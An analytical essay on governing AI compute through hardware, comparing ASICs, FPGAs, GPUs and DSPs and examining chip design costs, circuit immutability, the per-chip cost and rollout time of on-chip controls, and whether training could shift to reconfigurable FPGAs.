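# Chip design cost and immutability as a basis for governing AI compute

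## Four kinds of chip, and the case for building controls into them

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee or steer AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Training a large AI model ties up thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and governments have begun to use that dependence. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. Export rules rely on licences, contracts and customs checks. A more recent idea is to build part of the oversight into the chip itself, as a "hardware-enabled mechanism".

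One of the fuller statements of the idea is CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. A chip might do three jobs for a regulator:

- **Attest.** The chip issues a signed statement about its identity and state, which an outsider can check. The statement might also cover what the chip has computed, such as how much training it did.
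- **Limit.** The hardware blocks or slows certain work, say a training run above an agreed size, or any use by a buyer who obtained the chip in breach of export rules.
- **License.** The chip runs only while it holds a current key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time.

Much of the technology for on-chip controls already exists. Apple uses on-chip checks to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS concedes that firms do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. In compute governance, that attacker may well be the chip's owner. This has led to interest in two properties of chips that an owner cannot easily get around, their high design cost and the fact that parts of them never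 change after manufacture. How far those properties help depends on the kind of chip.

### What the four chips are

An **application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC)** is a chip designed for one kind of task. *Application-specific Integrated Circuit (asic)*, a reference entry from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, distinguishes ASICs by how they are made: the maker tailors the silicon to its function in the factory, and nobody configures it afterwards. Engineers describe the circuit's behaviour in a specialised language, software converts the description into a physical layout, and a foundry prints that layout in layers, using stencils called masks. The design work and masks are a large non-recurring engineering cost, which the firm pays before it sells any units. Each copy is then cheap to make, and it uses little power.

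Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the standard example in AI. Google announced the eighth generation on 22 April 2026, with separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and for running trained models, known as inference (TPU 8i), according to SiliconANGLE's *Two new TPUs to power the next wave of AI training* (2026). A single TPU 8t system links up to 9,600 chips, according to Vahdat's announcement for Google, *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

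A **field-programmable gate array (FPGA)** leaves the factory without a finished circuit. It holds an array of small logic blocks and a network of wiring, and the user loads a file, the bitstream, that tells the chip which circuit to form. IEEE's *Field programmable gate arrays* dates the first commercial device to 1985. The usual kind keeps its configuration in rewritable memory cells, so the same silicon can be a radar processor in the morning and a network switch in the afternoon. Some high-end devices even allow the user to rewrite one region while the rest carries on working. For AI, a current product is the Agilex family from the FPGA maker Altera. In April 2026 Altera (2026) released a compiler that spreads a trained neural network directly across an Agilex chip's hardware, for robots and other machines that need fast, predictable responses. (The accompanying claim of "ASIC-like performance"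 is the vendor's.)

A **graphics processing unit (GPU)** is a fixed chip with many cores that work in parallel on whatever program it receives. Designers built it for computer graphics, but it became the main chip used for AI because neural networks consist largely of identical multiplications that divide easily among many cores. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the obvious current example. Programmers write for them in CUDA, a dialect of C++. One attraction, according to an industry executive in Semiconductor Engineering's *Programmable Chips Evolve For Shifting Needs*, is that programmers can let the hardware handle how data maps to memory.

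A **digital signal processor (DSP)** is also fixed and programmable, but it is designed for long streams of multiply-and-add operations, which are used to filter sound or decode radio signals. IEEE's *Digital signal processors* traces the common DSP design to a 1982 Texas Instruments chip that performed 5 million such operations a second. Neural networks rely on the same arithmetic, which is why Qualcomm's Hexagon, a DSP found in phones, came to serve as a low-power AI accelerator (a loose term for any chip that does mainly AI work). In Semiconductor Engineering's *Complex Mix Of Processors At The Edge*, an executive at the chip designer Imagination Technologies calls Hexagon the most famous example of a DSP used this way. DSPs handle large matrices inefficiently, though, so Hexagon is used to run models on phones and would be a poor choice for training a frontier model.

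### Where the labels overlap

The four categories overlap. There is no official definition of an ASIC, according to All About Circuits, and engineers disagree about which components qualify.

A GPU's circuits are as fixed as a TPU's. The foundry prints both from masks, and neither Nvidia nor Google can rewire a chip after delivery. A TPU also runs software. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* says that a compiler called XLA translates the mathematical core of a model into TPU machine code, which the chip executes. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* lists a vector unit and a scalar unit among the standard parts of each core, alongside the matrix-multiplication units. Vahdat says that both of the new TPUs "can run various workloads", but the range is narrower than a GPU's, and Google's documentation advises against TPUs for programs that branch frequently or need high-precision arithmetic.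 GPUs have also become more like TPUs. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes current GPUs as general-purpose chips with added tensor cores, which are specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic.

FPGAs also mix fixed and programmable circuits. Most contain "DSP blocks", which are small ready-made arithmetic circuits, unlike a DSP, which is a whole processor that runs programs. DigiKey's *How to Deploy Edge AI on FPGAs with Familiar Tools* describes the version in two Agilex lines, where a hardwired engine multiplies ten pairs of 8-bit numbers and sums the results. The user chooses the engine's inputs but cannot turn it into a different circuit. Some designers also place a small patch of FPGA inside an ASIC, so that they can replace one algorithm later without making a new chip.

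So it is more useful to ask which *parts* of a chip can change, and three terms help with that. A chip is **programmable** if it can run different software on unchanged circuits. It is **reconfigurable** if someone can rearrange its circuits after manufacture. A part of a chip is **immutable** if nobody, including the maker, can change it after manufacture without physically altering the chip. The trade press often uses "programmable" for both of the first two properties, which is harmless in discussions of product design but quite misleading in discussions of control.

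GPUs, TPUs and DSPs are programmable, but their circuits are immutable. An FPGA's blocks and wires are also fixed during manufacturing, but the user can reconfigure how they connect. "Immutable" is a stronger term than "locked". For example, if a chip accepts new firmware (the low-level code that runs on its own controllers) only with the manufacturer's signature, the owner can't change that firmware at will. The manufacturer still can, and so can anyone who steals the signing key or forces the manufacturer to sign.

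### The argument in two steps

The case for building controls into AI chips starts with cost. Designing a chip suited to training large models is so expensive that few firms do it. A government that wants a control in every such chip can deal with a handful of design teams instead of the far larger number of chip owners. Engineers add the control to the design before the masks are made, so every chip made from them includes it.

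The second step of the argument is that hardware is permanent. An owner can delete or replace a program but not a circuit, so a control built into the silicon stays for the life of the chip. To get rid of it, an owner must physically tamper with each chip or obtain one without the control, and designing such a chip from scratch involves the same expense that kept the number of designers small. The two steps therefore support each other, which I think is the argument's main appeal.

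Few companies design chips, but the number has been growing. An executive at the design-software firm Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google make their own silicon, and that such companies used to have nothing to do with chips. CNAS also describes concentration, but in manufacturing. It argues that a small number of allied countries hold the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, so only those countries would need to coordinate. This could remain true even if design became cheap.

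A permanent circuit can also become ineffective, for instance if it only passes readings to software that the owner controls. And not every advocate of on-chip controls wants permanence. CNAS sketches a design in which a hardened security module keeps the chip from running unless its firmware is valid and up to date. Only the hardware that enforces this check would be immutable. The rules would be in firmware, so that a regulator could revise them and engineers could fix mistakes.

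### Early versions of the argument

Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains both parts of the argument, though in separate places. Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, observed that chips trade flexibility for performance. Specialised hardware is faster than general-purpose hardware at the task it was designed for, but it has fewer uses and is "less easy to change after it is deployed".

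Hwang saw this mostly as a problem. If a manufacturer wires a trained model into a chip and the model later turns out to be biased or easy to manipulate, fixing it may require replacing the processor, whereas a software model would need only an update. The problem is worst in products that ship with no central way to change their behaviour. Hwang expected this to push companies to check models more thoroughly before release and regulators to place more duties on the models' creators. He also thought efficient specialised chips make oversight harder, because they let people run AI on their own devices instead of on cloud services that might track and halt harmful activity.

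In the paper's conclusion, Hwang argues that hardware and its production are more centralised, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation than software and data. He names export controls, trade and industrial policy, and regulations or standards that favour particular architectures as policy tools. He does not propose building controls into chips, or suggest that the difficulty of changing a chip helps regulators. He also warns that governing AI through hardware may not work indefinitely, since new methods might reduce the need for computing power, and dependence on scarce hardware might itself push researchers to find them. Google's 9,600-chip training systems suggest that the need has not yet fallen at the largest scale.

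Hwang's observation about inflexibility is hard to extend to training. His clearest case is an inference chip with a finished model wired into it. A training chip must stay programmable because it has to run many different models, including ones nobody had thought of when it was designed. In 2018 he expected most training to remain on GPUs for the near term, though he noted that the newest TPU could already train models. TPU 8t is now an ASIC built mainly for training, and it takes new software all the time.

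*Benchmarking Contemporary Deep Learning Hardware and Frameworks* (Dai, 2019) includes a table rating ASICs, FPGAs and GPUs on eleven qualities. On "upgradability", ASICs score low, FPGAs moderate and GPUs high. The survey explains that GPUs are the most flexible after deployment and ASICs are the hardest to update after delivery. The table below shows two of the survey's ratings alongside the distinction between software and circuits.

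| | ASIC | FPGA | GPU | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI product | TPU 8t | Agilex | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Hexagon |
| Runs new software on unchanged circuits | Yes, in the case of a TPU | Only if it contains a processor, built in or configured | Yes | Yes |
| User can rearrange the circuits | No | Yes | No | No |
| Upgradability (Dai) | Low | Moderate | High | Not rated |
| Research costs (Dai) | High | Moderate | Low | Not rated |

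Low upgradability is a drawback for a buyer, because the chip may not run new kinds of model well. It could be an advantage for a control, because an owner who can hardly add a function to the chip may also find it hard to remove one, provided the control is in the part of the chip that is hard to change.

These ratings are weak evidence, however. They are qualitative judgements, the one for upgradability relies on a single earlier source, and the survey is not always consistent (on compatibility, its table places FPGAs above ASICs while its text does the reverse). More importantly, upgradability here mostly concerns software. GPUs score highest and FPGAs second, but a ranking by how firmly the circuits are fixed would put GPUs level with ASICs and FPGAs last, because FPGAs are the only chips whose circuits a user can rearrange.

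The rating for research costs needs similar care. Dai scores GPUs low because they are affordable devices, but that reflects what a researcher pays to buy one. What Nvidia pays to design a GPU is what determines how many firms a regulator would have to deal with.

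## What design cost does for a control

Chip designers rarely publish what a chip cost to design, so most discussions rely on estimates from one consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). In 2018 IBS put the cost of designing a 5 nm chip at $542.2 million, and it later estimated $725 million for 2 nm. (The "nm" labels name generations of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer.) The real cost of entry is probably lower than these figures, which very few firms could afford, and other factors seem to do more to keep the number of designers small.

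### Where the money goes

Software is the largest item in the 2 nm estimate, at about $314 million, according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Nobody can use a new accelerator without compilers and drivers. Verification, which means simulating and testing the design before manufacture, accounts for about $154 million. The remaining $257 million or so covers the architecture, the physical layout, the masks, and blocks licensed from other firms, which are ready-made designs for standard parts of a chip. A designer can develop these blocks in-house, but then it pays for engineers' time instead of license fees.

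High design cost is a much bigger obstacle for buyers who want a chip without a control than for the chip's designer. An outsider starting from nothing has to pay the full design cost, including software. A firm that already has a working design pays far less, because it only has to remove the control, verify the result and buy new masks. Nvidia has shown that an incumbent can bring out a variant quickly, although downgrading a chip is easier than most changes. The United States banned sales of Nvidia's H800 chip to China in October 2023, and by February 2024 the company was shipping the H20, a heavily downgraded chip of the same generation, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing.

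The usual objection to the IBS figures is that no real firm matches their assumptions. IBS assumes a fairly large chip from a company that owns no earlier designs and develops everything itself. In practice, startups license whatever they can and verify only the parts they add, while established firms reuse circuits and code from earlier products. A Siemens executive told Semiconductor Engineering that a company such as Nvidia or Qualcomm takes one architecture, improves it while moving to the new process, and develops a family of chips from it.

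IBS has also cut its own estimates sharply. In 2014 it put the cost of a 16/14 nm chip at about $310 million, and by 2018 it had lowered that to $106 million. Its 28 nm estimate fell from about $85 million to $51 million. IBS may have overshot at first, or costs may really drop that steeply once engineers have learned a process. Semiconductor Engineering suggests that a similar discount would bring the 5 nm chip down to around $280 million, but the result depends on the revision used. The 16/14 nm cut gives about $185 million, and the 28 nm cut gives about $325 million.

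A cruder method is to look at how much a startup had spent by the time its first chip came out. Innovium, which made chips for network switches, built its first one with $150 million. It raised $402 million in total and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021, so it developed three generations of chips, the third at 7 nm, for less than $260 million. A large AI accelerator presumably costs more to design than a network switch chip. Shilov points out that Nvidia spends hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, developing a whole product line. Semiconductor Engineering, despite its objections, accepts that the IBS numbers are the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs. A range of $150 million to $700 million for a firm's first leading-edge chip is about as precise as this evidence allows.

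Design costs may also be falling. The market-research firm TrendForce, in *The 2026 Semiconductor Inflection Point* (2026), expects AI-based design software to open chip development to more firms. Higher computing costs offset some of the saving, because engineers who can explore more versions of a design run more simulations.

Public cost estimates for the AI chips on sale in 2025 and 2026 are for production, not design. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Google's TPU v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Google pays about $12,000 for each one to Broadcom, which turns Google's architecture into a physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Amazon's equivalent, Trainium2, costs Amazon about $4,000. The gap between production cost and price covers the designer's one-off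 costs and profit.

### Unit cost and the break-even volume

A one-off cost matters less when more chips share it. If N is the non-recurring engineering cost, V is the number of chips and c is the cost of making each one, then:

**unit cost = N / V + c**

An FPGA user avoids most of N. The FPGA's maker has already designed the chip and bought the masks, and it recovers that money from all its customers through the price. The user pays only to develop a bitstream, but then pays more for each chip. An ASIC becomes the cheaper choice when the volume exceeds:

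**V\* = (N of the ASIC − N of the FPGA) / (c of the FPGA − c of the ASIC)**

Suppose an ASIC costs $150 million to design, as Innovium's first chip did, and $1,000 a chip to make. The FPGA version costs $5 million to develop and $6,000 a chip to buy. (The other three figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple.) The break-even volume is the $145 million difference in development cost divided by the $5,000 difference in cost per chip, or 29,000 chips.

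| Chips needed | ASIC, cost of each | FPGA, cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $16,000 | $6,500 |
| 29,000 | $6,172 | $6,172 |
| 100,000 | $2,500 | $6,050 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,150 | $6,005 |

The break-even volume is sensitive to the inputs. It rises to about 107,000 chips with the IBS figure of $542 million instead of $150 million. The formula also assumes that one FPGA does the work of one ASIC. If it took four FPGAs to match one ASIC, the FPGAs would cost $24,000, and the ASIC would become cheaper after only about 6,300 chips.

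On these assumptions, a buyer has a financial reason to use FPGAs if it needs a few thousand chips, but not if it needs a few hundred thousand. Large AI developers are well into the second group.

### What a control adds to each chip

The same formula gives the cost of a control. Suppose that designing and verifying an on-chip control costs $50 million. Over 5 million GPUs, that is $10 a chip. Over 50,000 custom ASICs it is $1,000 a chip. (Each chip also needs a little extra silicon for the control, which adds to c.)

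Whether $1,000 is too much depends on the price of the chip and how much someone wants the control. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a small auditable processor that would monitor whether each accelerator follows agreed rules. Their rough guess is that AI developers could accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if the scheme had high-level support. An extra $1,000 is about 8% of what Google pays for a TPU v7 and 25% of the cost of a Trainium2, while an extra $10 is 0.04% of the price of a $25,000 GPU.

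At actual production volumes, the contrast between GPUs and ASICs is much weaker than in the example. The table below divides the same hypothetical $50 million by the number of chips that Epoch AI estimates each designer had delivered by late 2025 or early 2026.

| Chip | Kind | Units | Control, per chip | Approximate price or cost to buyer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | GPU | 4,000,000 | $13 | $25,000 | 0.05% |
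| Google TPU v6e | ASIC | 2,260,000 | $22 | $4,100 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | ASIC | 1,400,000 | $36 | $4,000 | 0.9% |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | ASIC | 135,000 | $370 | $8,500 | 4% |
| AMD MI325X | GPU | 79,000 | $630 | $15,000 | 4% |

Google and Amazon could add the control for less than 1% of the chip's cost. The cost of AMD's MI325X, a GPU that sold poorly, would rise by about the same percentage as that of the accelerator from Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer. Nearly all of the difference in percentage increases comes from volume rather than the type of chip.

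Designers could also share the cost. Suppose $40 million of the $50 million pays for a standard block that every designer licenses, and the other $10 million pays for fitting it to one chip. If 8 million chips carry the block, the shared part costs $5 a chip. A designer making 50,000 ASICs would then pay $205 a chip instead of $1,000. Sharing is easier if the block is self-contained. According to Petrie and Aarne, building a control deeply into an accelerator may make it harder for an attacker to disable, but also makes it harder to audit and to move to other accelerators.

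Without such sharing, a mandatory control would burden small designers most. Exempting short production runs would ease that burden but could leave a lot of computing power uncontrolled. A run of 50,000 accelerators has more than five times as many chips as one of Google's largest TPU 8t systems.

### Does high cost keep the number of designers small?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares designers in "H100-equivalents", a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3. The measure does not account for differences in memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice. The world's stock of AI chips had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share at over 60%, and the other shares below follow from its estimates for each designer.

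| Designer | Share of AI compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 60% |
| Google | About 20% |
| Amazon | About 5% |
| AMD | About 5% |
| Huawei | 3–4% |
| Cambricon | Under 1% |

Epoch AI believes the designers it leaves out would together add less than 10% to the total. The first step of the argument therefore starts from the true premise that a regulator in Washington could reach roughly nine-tenths of the compute in the table by dealing with four American companies.

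It is less clear that design cost is the reason. On paper, about 1.5 Trainium2 chips match one H100. They cost Amazon around $6,000, against about $25,000 for the H100, so Amazon saves $19,000 per H100-equivalent. Even if Amazon had paid the full $725 million of the IBS estimate to design Trainium2, it would have recovered the money after about 38,000 H100-equivalents, or 57,000 Trainium2 chips, and it has deployed 1.4 million. This calculation relies on paper specifications and ignores the continuing cost of software, but the margin is wide enough that neither is likely to reverse the result. For a company that buys AI chips by the hundred thousand, design cost is fairly small compared with the savings from avoiding Nvidia's margins.

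Other large buyers have evidently reached the same conclusion:

- **Google** has the largest programme. Its TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates, and in 2026 it began selling them to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic.
- **Amazon** released Trainium3 in December 2025. Its main customer for the previous generation was also Anthropic.
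- **Meta** disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power.
- **Microsoft** has a chip called Maia and has published little about it. Epoch AI says that Meta and Microsoft both make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

OpenAI has so far relied mainly on computing rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, though it has also signed a major deal with Cerebras, a startup that designs its own AI chips. *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy* (Oman Observer, February 2026) described the effect on Nvidia's business so far as small but meaningful.

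Intel's experience also suggests that design cost isn't the main barrier. Intel could afford to design a series of AI accelerators called Gaudi but couldn't find enough customers for them. It missed a 2024 sales target of only $500 million and wrote off $361 million in Gaudi-related inventory the following year. Someone building chips to avoid a control wouldn't need customers, only enough chips for their own use.

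New designers can also hire outside design firms. Broadcom does the physical design of Google's TPU and is Meta's partner on MTIA, while Marvell and Alchip work with Amazon. This lowers the barrier to entry, but it may also help a regulator, since several companies' chips pass through the same few design houses.

In-house chips create a further problem because their designer is also their main owner. When Nvidia sells a GPU to a cloud company, Nvidia has no particular reason to help the buyer get round a control. Google designs its TPUs and owns most of them, so a regulator would be asking Google to build a restriction on itself, and someone outside the company would have to check that it worked.

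Ownership of AI chips is also fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A regulator could oversee those five companies directly, so dealing with a few chip designers instead would save little work. A control in the chip helps mostly with the other 29%, and with chips whose owners a regulator can't find or trust.

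### Fabrication, packaging and memory

People in this debate tend to confuse several kinds of concentration, of which design is the weakest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce agreements on AI, lists the others. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators use. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

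These positions are much harder to challenge than Nvidia's. IBS estimates that a factory that could make 50,000 wafers a month at 2 nm would cost about $28 billion, according to Morphy's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. That is almost 40 times the IBS estimate for designing a chip at the same node, and the factory would still need ASML's machines and people who know how to run them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

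A foundry and a designer can help a regulator in different ways. TSMC could count the chips it makes, report who ordered them, and refuse designs that lack an approved control. It would struggle to tell on its own whether a control in a customer's circuits worked, so the designer would still have to cooperate. But refusing designs at the foundry would work no matter how many firms could afford to design an AI chip, though more designers would mean more checking.

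China is the main exception. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, would have little reason to enforce an American control. It makes Cambricon's Siyuan 590 on a process roughly comparable to TSMC's 7 nm, and someone using these chips to avoid a control would need about four to match the computing power of one H100. Huawei's chips are stronger, but until export rules tightened, Huawei depended on processor dies from TSMC and on imported memory. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad, so an agreement that left China out would miss at least that share.

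### The price in time

A control built into a chip's circuits can only be introduced in a new chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding one to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1–4 years. This is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules, though some sources say a major architecture change takes the company three years from design to release. After the new generation launches, the old one remains useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7–3.9 years. The total is 3.7–7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work in earnest. If work started in October 2026, the controlled chips would finish displacing the others between mid-2030 and autumn 2034.

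In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security for on-chip governance with 18 months to 4 years of technical effort. That covers only development. Adding Petrie and Aarne's replacement period gives 4.2–7.9 years, which is nearly the same range as theirs. Onni Aarne is an author of both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

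The replacement period depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Very little of it comes from old chips wearing out. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If capacity grows by a factor of g each year and every new chip carries the control, the share without it after t years is:

**uncontrolled share = 1 / g^t**

If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold each year, the share made up of uncontrolled chips falls to 30% after one year and 9% after two. It falls to about 4% after 2.7 years, the lower end of Petrie and Aarne's range, and 1% after 3.9. If the stock only doubled each year, uncontrolled chips would still make up 15% of it after 2.7 years and would take about 4.6 years to fall to 4%. Petrie and Aarne also say that a slowdown in chip sales would lengthen the transition.

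Chips without the control can fall as a share of the total without falling in number. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will mostly keep working for years, and so will everything else sold before the first controlled generation appears. These chips may become uncompetitive at the frontier but still be able to train models that were at the frontier a few years earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the computing power needed to produce dangerous capabilities may decline over time. In that case, old chips could become more of a concern as they age.

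Many of these chips would also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. They call the units chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

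A regulator cannot add a control to the silicon of a GPU that has already been made. The alternatives are faster to deploy but less secure. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting an extra device to existing servers, for example by replacing the component that connects an accelerator to the network. The device would need a protective enclosure, because an attacker would find it easier to separate from the accelerator than to remove part of the chip. New firmware would be quicker still, but it can only be as secure as the protections the chip already has. CNAS recommends starting with firmware that applies an early form of operating licence to chips exported to places where smuggling is likely.

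The delay is also a reason to add controls before anyone has decided to use them. CNAS notes that a government could require the security features in new chips and leave them inactive until it needed them. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. By their estimates, a manufacturer starting in October 2026 would have the first chips with a built-in control in late 2027 at the earliest and in late 2030 at the latest, when most of that construction would be over.

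## What users can reconfigure, and whether training could move to another kind of chip

An owner who wants to avoid a control on GPUs or AI ASICs may be able to buy a different kind of chip that lacks the control instead of designing a new one. FPGAs are the obvious candidate because their owners can reconfigure the circuit. Accelerators derived from DSPs are another. Whether either would work for training depends mostly on how much performance a developer loses by switching.

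### What the owner can change

On a GPU, DSP or TPU, the owner can change the programs (or compiled models, in the TPU's case) but not the circuits. A program might avoid using a control built into the circuits but cannot delete it.

An FPGA's owner can also change the circuit. *Beyond the GPU* (Urías Jiménez, 2025) lists the chip's main parts as logic blocks, routing, memory blocks, clock circuits, external connections and some ready-made functional units. The logic blocks consist mainly of lookup tables, which are small memories that store the output for each combination of inputs. A table with two inputs holds four bits, one each for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If those bits are 0, 0, 0, 1, the table behaves as an AND gate. If the owner changes them to 0, 1, 1, 1, the same silicon becomes an OR gate. Modern FPGAs commonly use tables with six inputs, which hold 64 bits each.

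The routing works in a similar way. Wires run in a grid between the logic blocks, with electronic switches where they meet, and a memory cell holds each switch open or closed. The bitstream contains the settings for all these cells and for the memory and arithmetic blocks. On most FPGAs, the cells lose their contents when the power goes off, so the chip reloads its bitstream at every start. The owner can replace the whole circuit by supplying a different bitstream, unless someone has locked the chip to bitstreams with a particular signature.

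Owners can even build their own AI processor from FPGA logic. In Project Brainwave, as Urías Jiménez describes it, Microsoft built a neural-network processor with its own instructions this way, so that users could run models without designing hardware. In tests on the Bing search engine, the processor responded more than ten times faster than ordinary processors.

It is hard to put a usage meter in an FPGA because its maker doesn't know what circuit the owner will form. Nvidia knows where the arithmetic units are on its GPUs and could build a meter next to them. If an FPGA's meter is part of the bitstream, it disappears when the owner loads a different bitstream. The maker could attach meters to the hardwired DSP blocks, but the owner could bypass them by making slower, larger multipliers out of lookup tables.

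### Why a configurable circuit is larger and slower

A simple gate in an ASIC needs only a few transistors. On an FPGA, the same gate may occupy a lookup table with 64 memory cells and the circuitry to select one of them. The routing takes up more silicon, because the chip needs enough wires and switches for circuits its maker has never seen. Any one design leaves many of those wires and switches unused.

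FPGAs are slower than fixed chips for two reasons. A lookup table takes about as long to compute a simple function as a complicated one, and signals have to pass through switches on their way between tables. *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025) reports that the routing delay is two to five times the logic delay in many realistic designs, so signals spend between two-thirds and five-sixths of their time in the wiring. *AMG* (2023), a paper on multipliers for FPGAs, gives a lower share of about half for the slowest path, which sets the speed of the whole circuit. The extra wires and switches also use power, because the chip must charge and discharge them each time a signal changes.

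The hardwired blocks reduce these penalties. A multiplier inside a DSP block is a fixed circuit, so it is nearly as compact as one in an ASIC. FPGAs therefore do best at tasks that suit their hardwired blocks, and worst at tasks that need a lot of general logic.

### How large the gap is

In a classic 2007 study, Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose compared identical circuits on an FPGA and in ASICs, both made on a 90 nm process. According to *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025), they found that delays were 3–4 times longer on the FPGA, area was 5–15 times larger and power consumption was 5–14 times higher. The area range looks low for circuits that can't use the FPGA's hardwired blocks. *On-Board Vision Processing For Small UAVs* (2015) cites an estimate of 40 times the area for designs that use only lookup tables and flip-flops (cells that store one bit), and says hardwired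 multipliers and memories reduce this substantially.

*Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2026) compares the carbon footprints of FPGAs, ASICs, GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs). It is the most useful source for newer ratios, which it takes from earlier studies. Each figure below shows how many times as much silicon or power an FPGA needs as the other chip to deliver the same performance.

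| FPGA compared with | Task | Area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | Neural networks | 4 | 3 |
| ASIC | Image processing | 7.4 | 1.25 |
| ASIC | Cryptography | 1 | 1 |
| GPU | Recurrent neural network, tuned for performance | 4.4 | 1.02 |
| GPU | Recurrent neural network, tuned for energy efficiency | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| GPU | Particle-physics data | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| CPU | Llama 2, a language model | 0.78 | 0.09 |

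FPGAs beat GPUs in the particle-physics case, where the work is specialised and GPUs are partly idle. The neural-network rows are more relevant here, and they show an FPGA needing three to four times the silicon of a GPU or ASIC. Those ratios probably understate the disadvantage of FPGAs today, because the GPU comparison for recurrent networks dates from 2019 and GPU designers have since devoted much more of each chip to matrix arithmetic.

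Sudarshan and colleagues find that FPGAs can still have a smaller carbon footprint than ASICs when the work changes often. In their main neural-network case, the FPGA's footprint becomes the smaller one once it has served three applications. They assume that every new application requires a new ASIC. That is reasonable for a chip with one fixed function, but a TPU can run a new model as soon as someone compiles it. For AI training, the advantage of a reconfigurable circuit is therefore much smaller than these results suggest.

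### Published attempts to train on FPGAs

Training asks more of a chip than running a finished model. Much of a neural network's work is multiplying a matrix of weights W by a matrix of inputs X to get an output Y. *TrainDeeploy* (2026), a paper on training small models on tiny devices, sets out what training adds. Let L be the model's error and Δ the rate at which L changes with Y. The chip then has to compute:

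- **Y = WX**, the forward pass, which is all that inference needs;
- **∂L/∂X = WᵀΔ**, which carries the error back to the previous layer;
- **∂L/∂W = ΔXᵀ**, which shows how to adjust the weights.

Training takes three multiplications for each one in inference. The chip must also store intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, and it generally has to use 16- or 32-bit floating-point numbers, whereas inference often works with low-precision integers. FPGAs handle low-precision integers well but have little on-chip memory, so both requirements make training on them harder. Xu and colleagues give these as reasons why full training on FPGAs is uncommon, along with lower peak throughput and the difficulty of keeping up with fast-changing training methods. Trying a new method on an FPGA may require designing a new circuit, whereas a GPU needs only new code.

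The published results involve models far smaller than frontier AI models. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) claims the first FPGA accelerator for training transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The researchers used one AMD Alveo U50 card and models of 36.7 to 93.5 megabytes. At four bytes per number, the largest had about 23 million parameters, so a model with 100 billion would be more than 4,000 times larger. To fit training into less than 30 megabytes of on-chip memory, they replaced the large weight matrices with products of much smaller ones and trained on one example at a time. The card used as little as a quarter of the energy per pass through the data that an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, used with the same compressed method.

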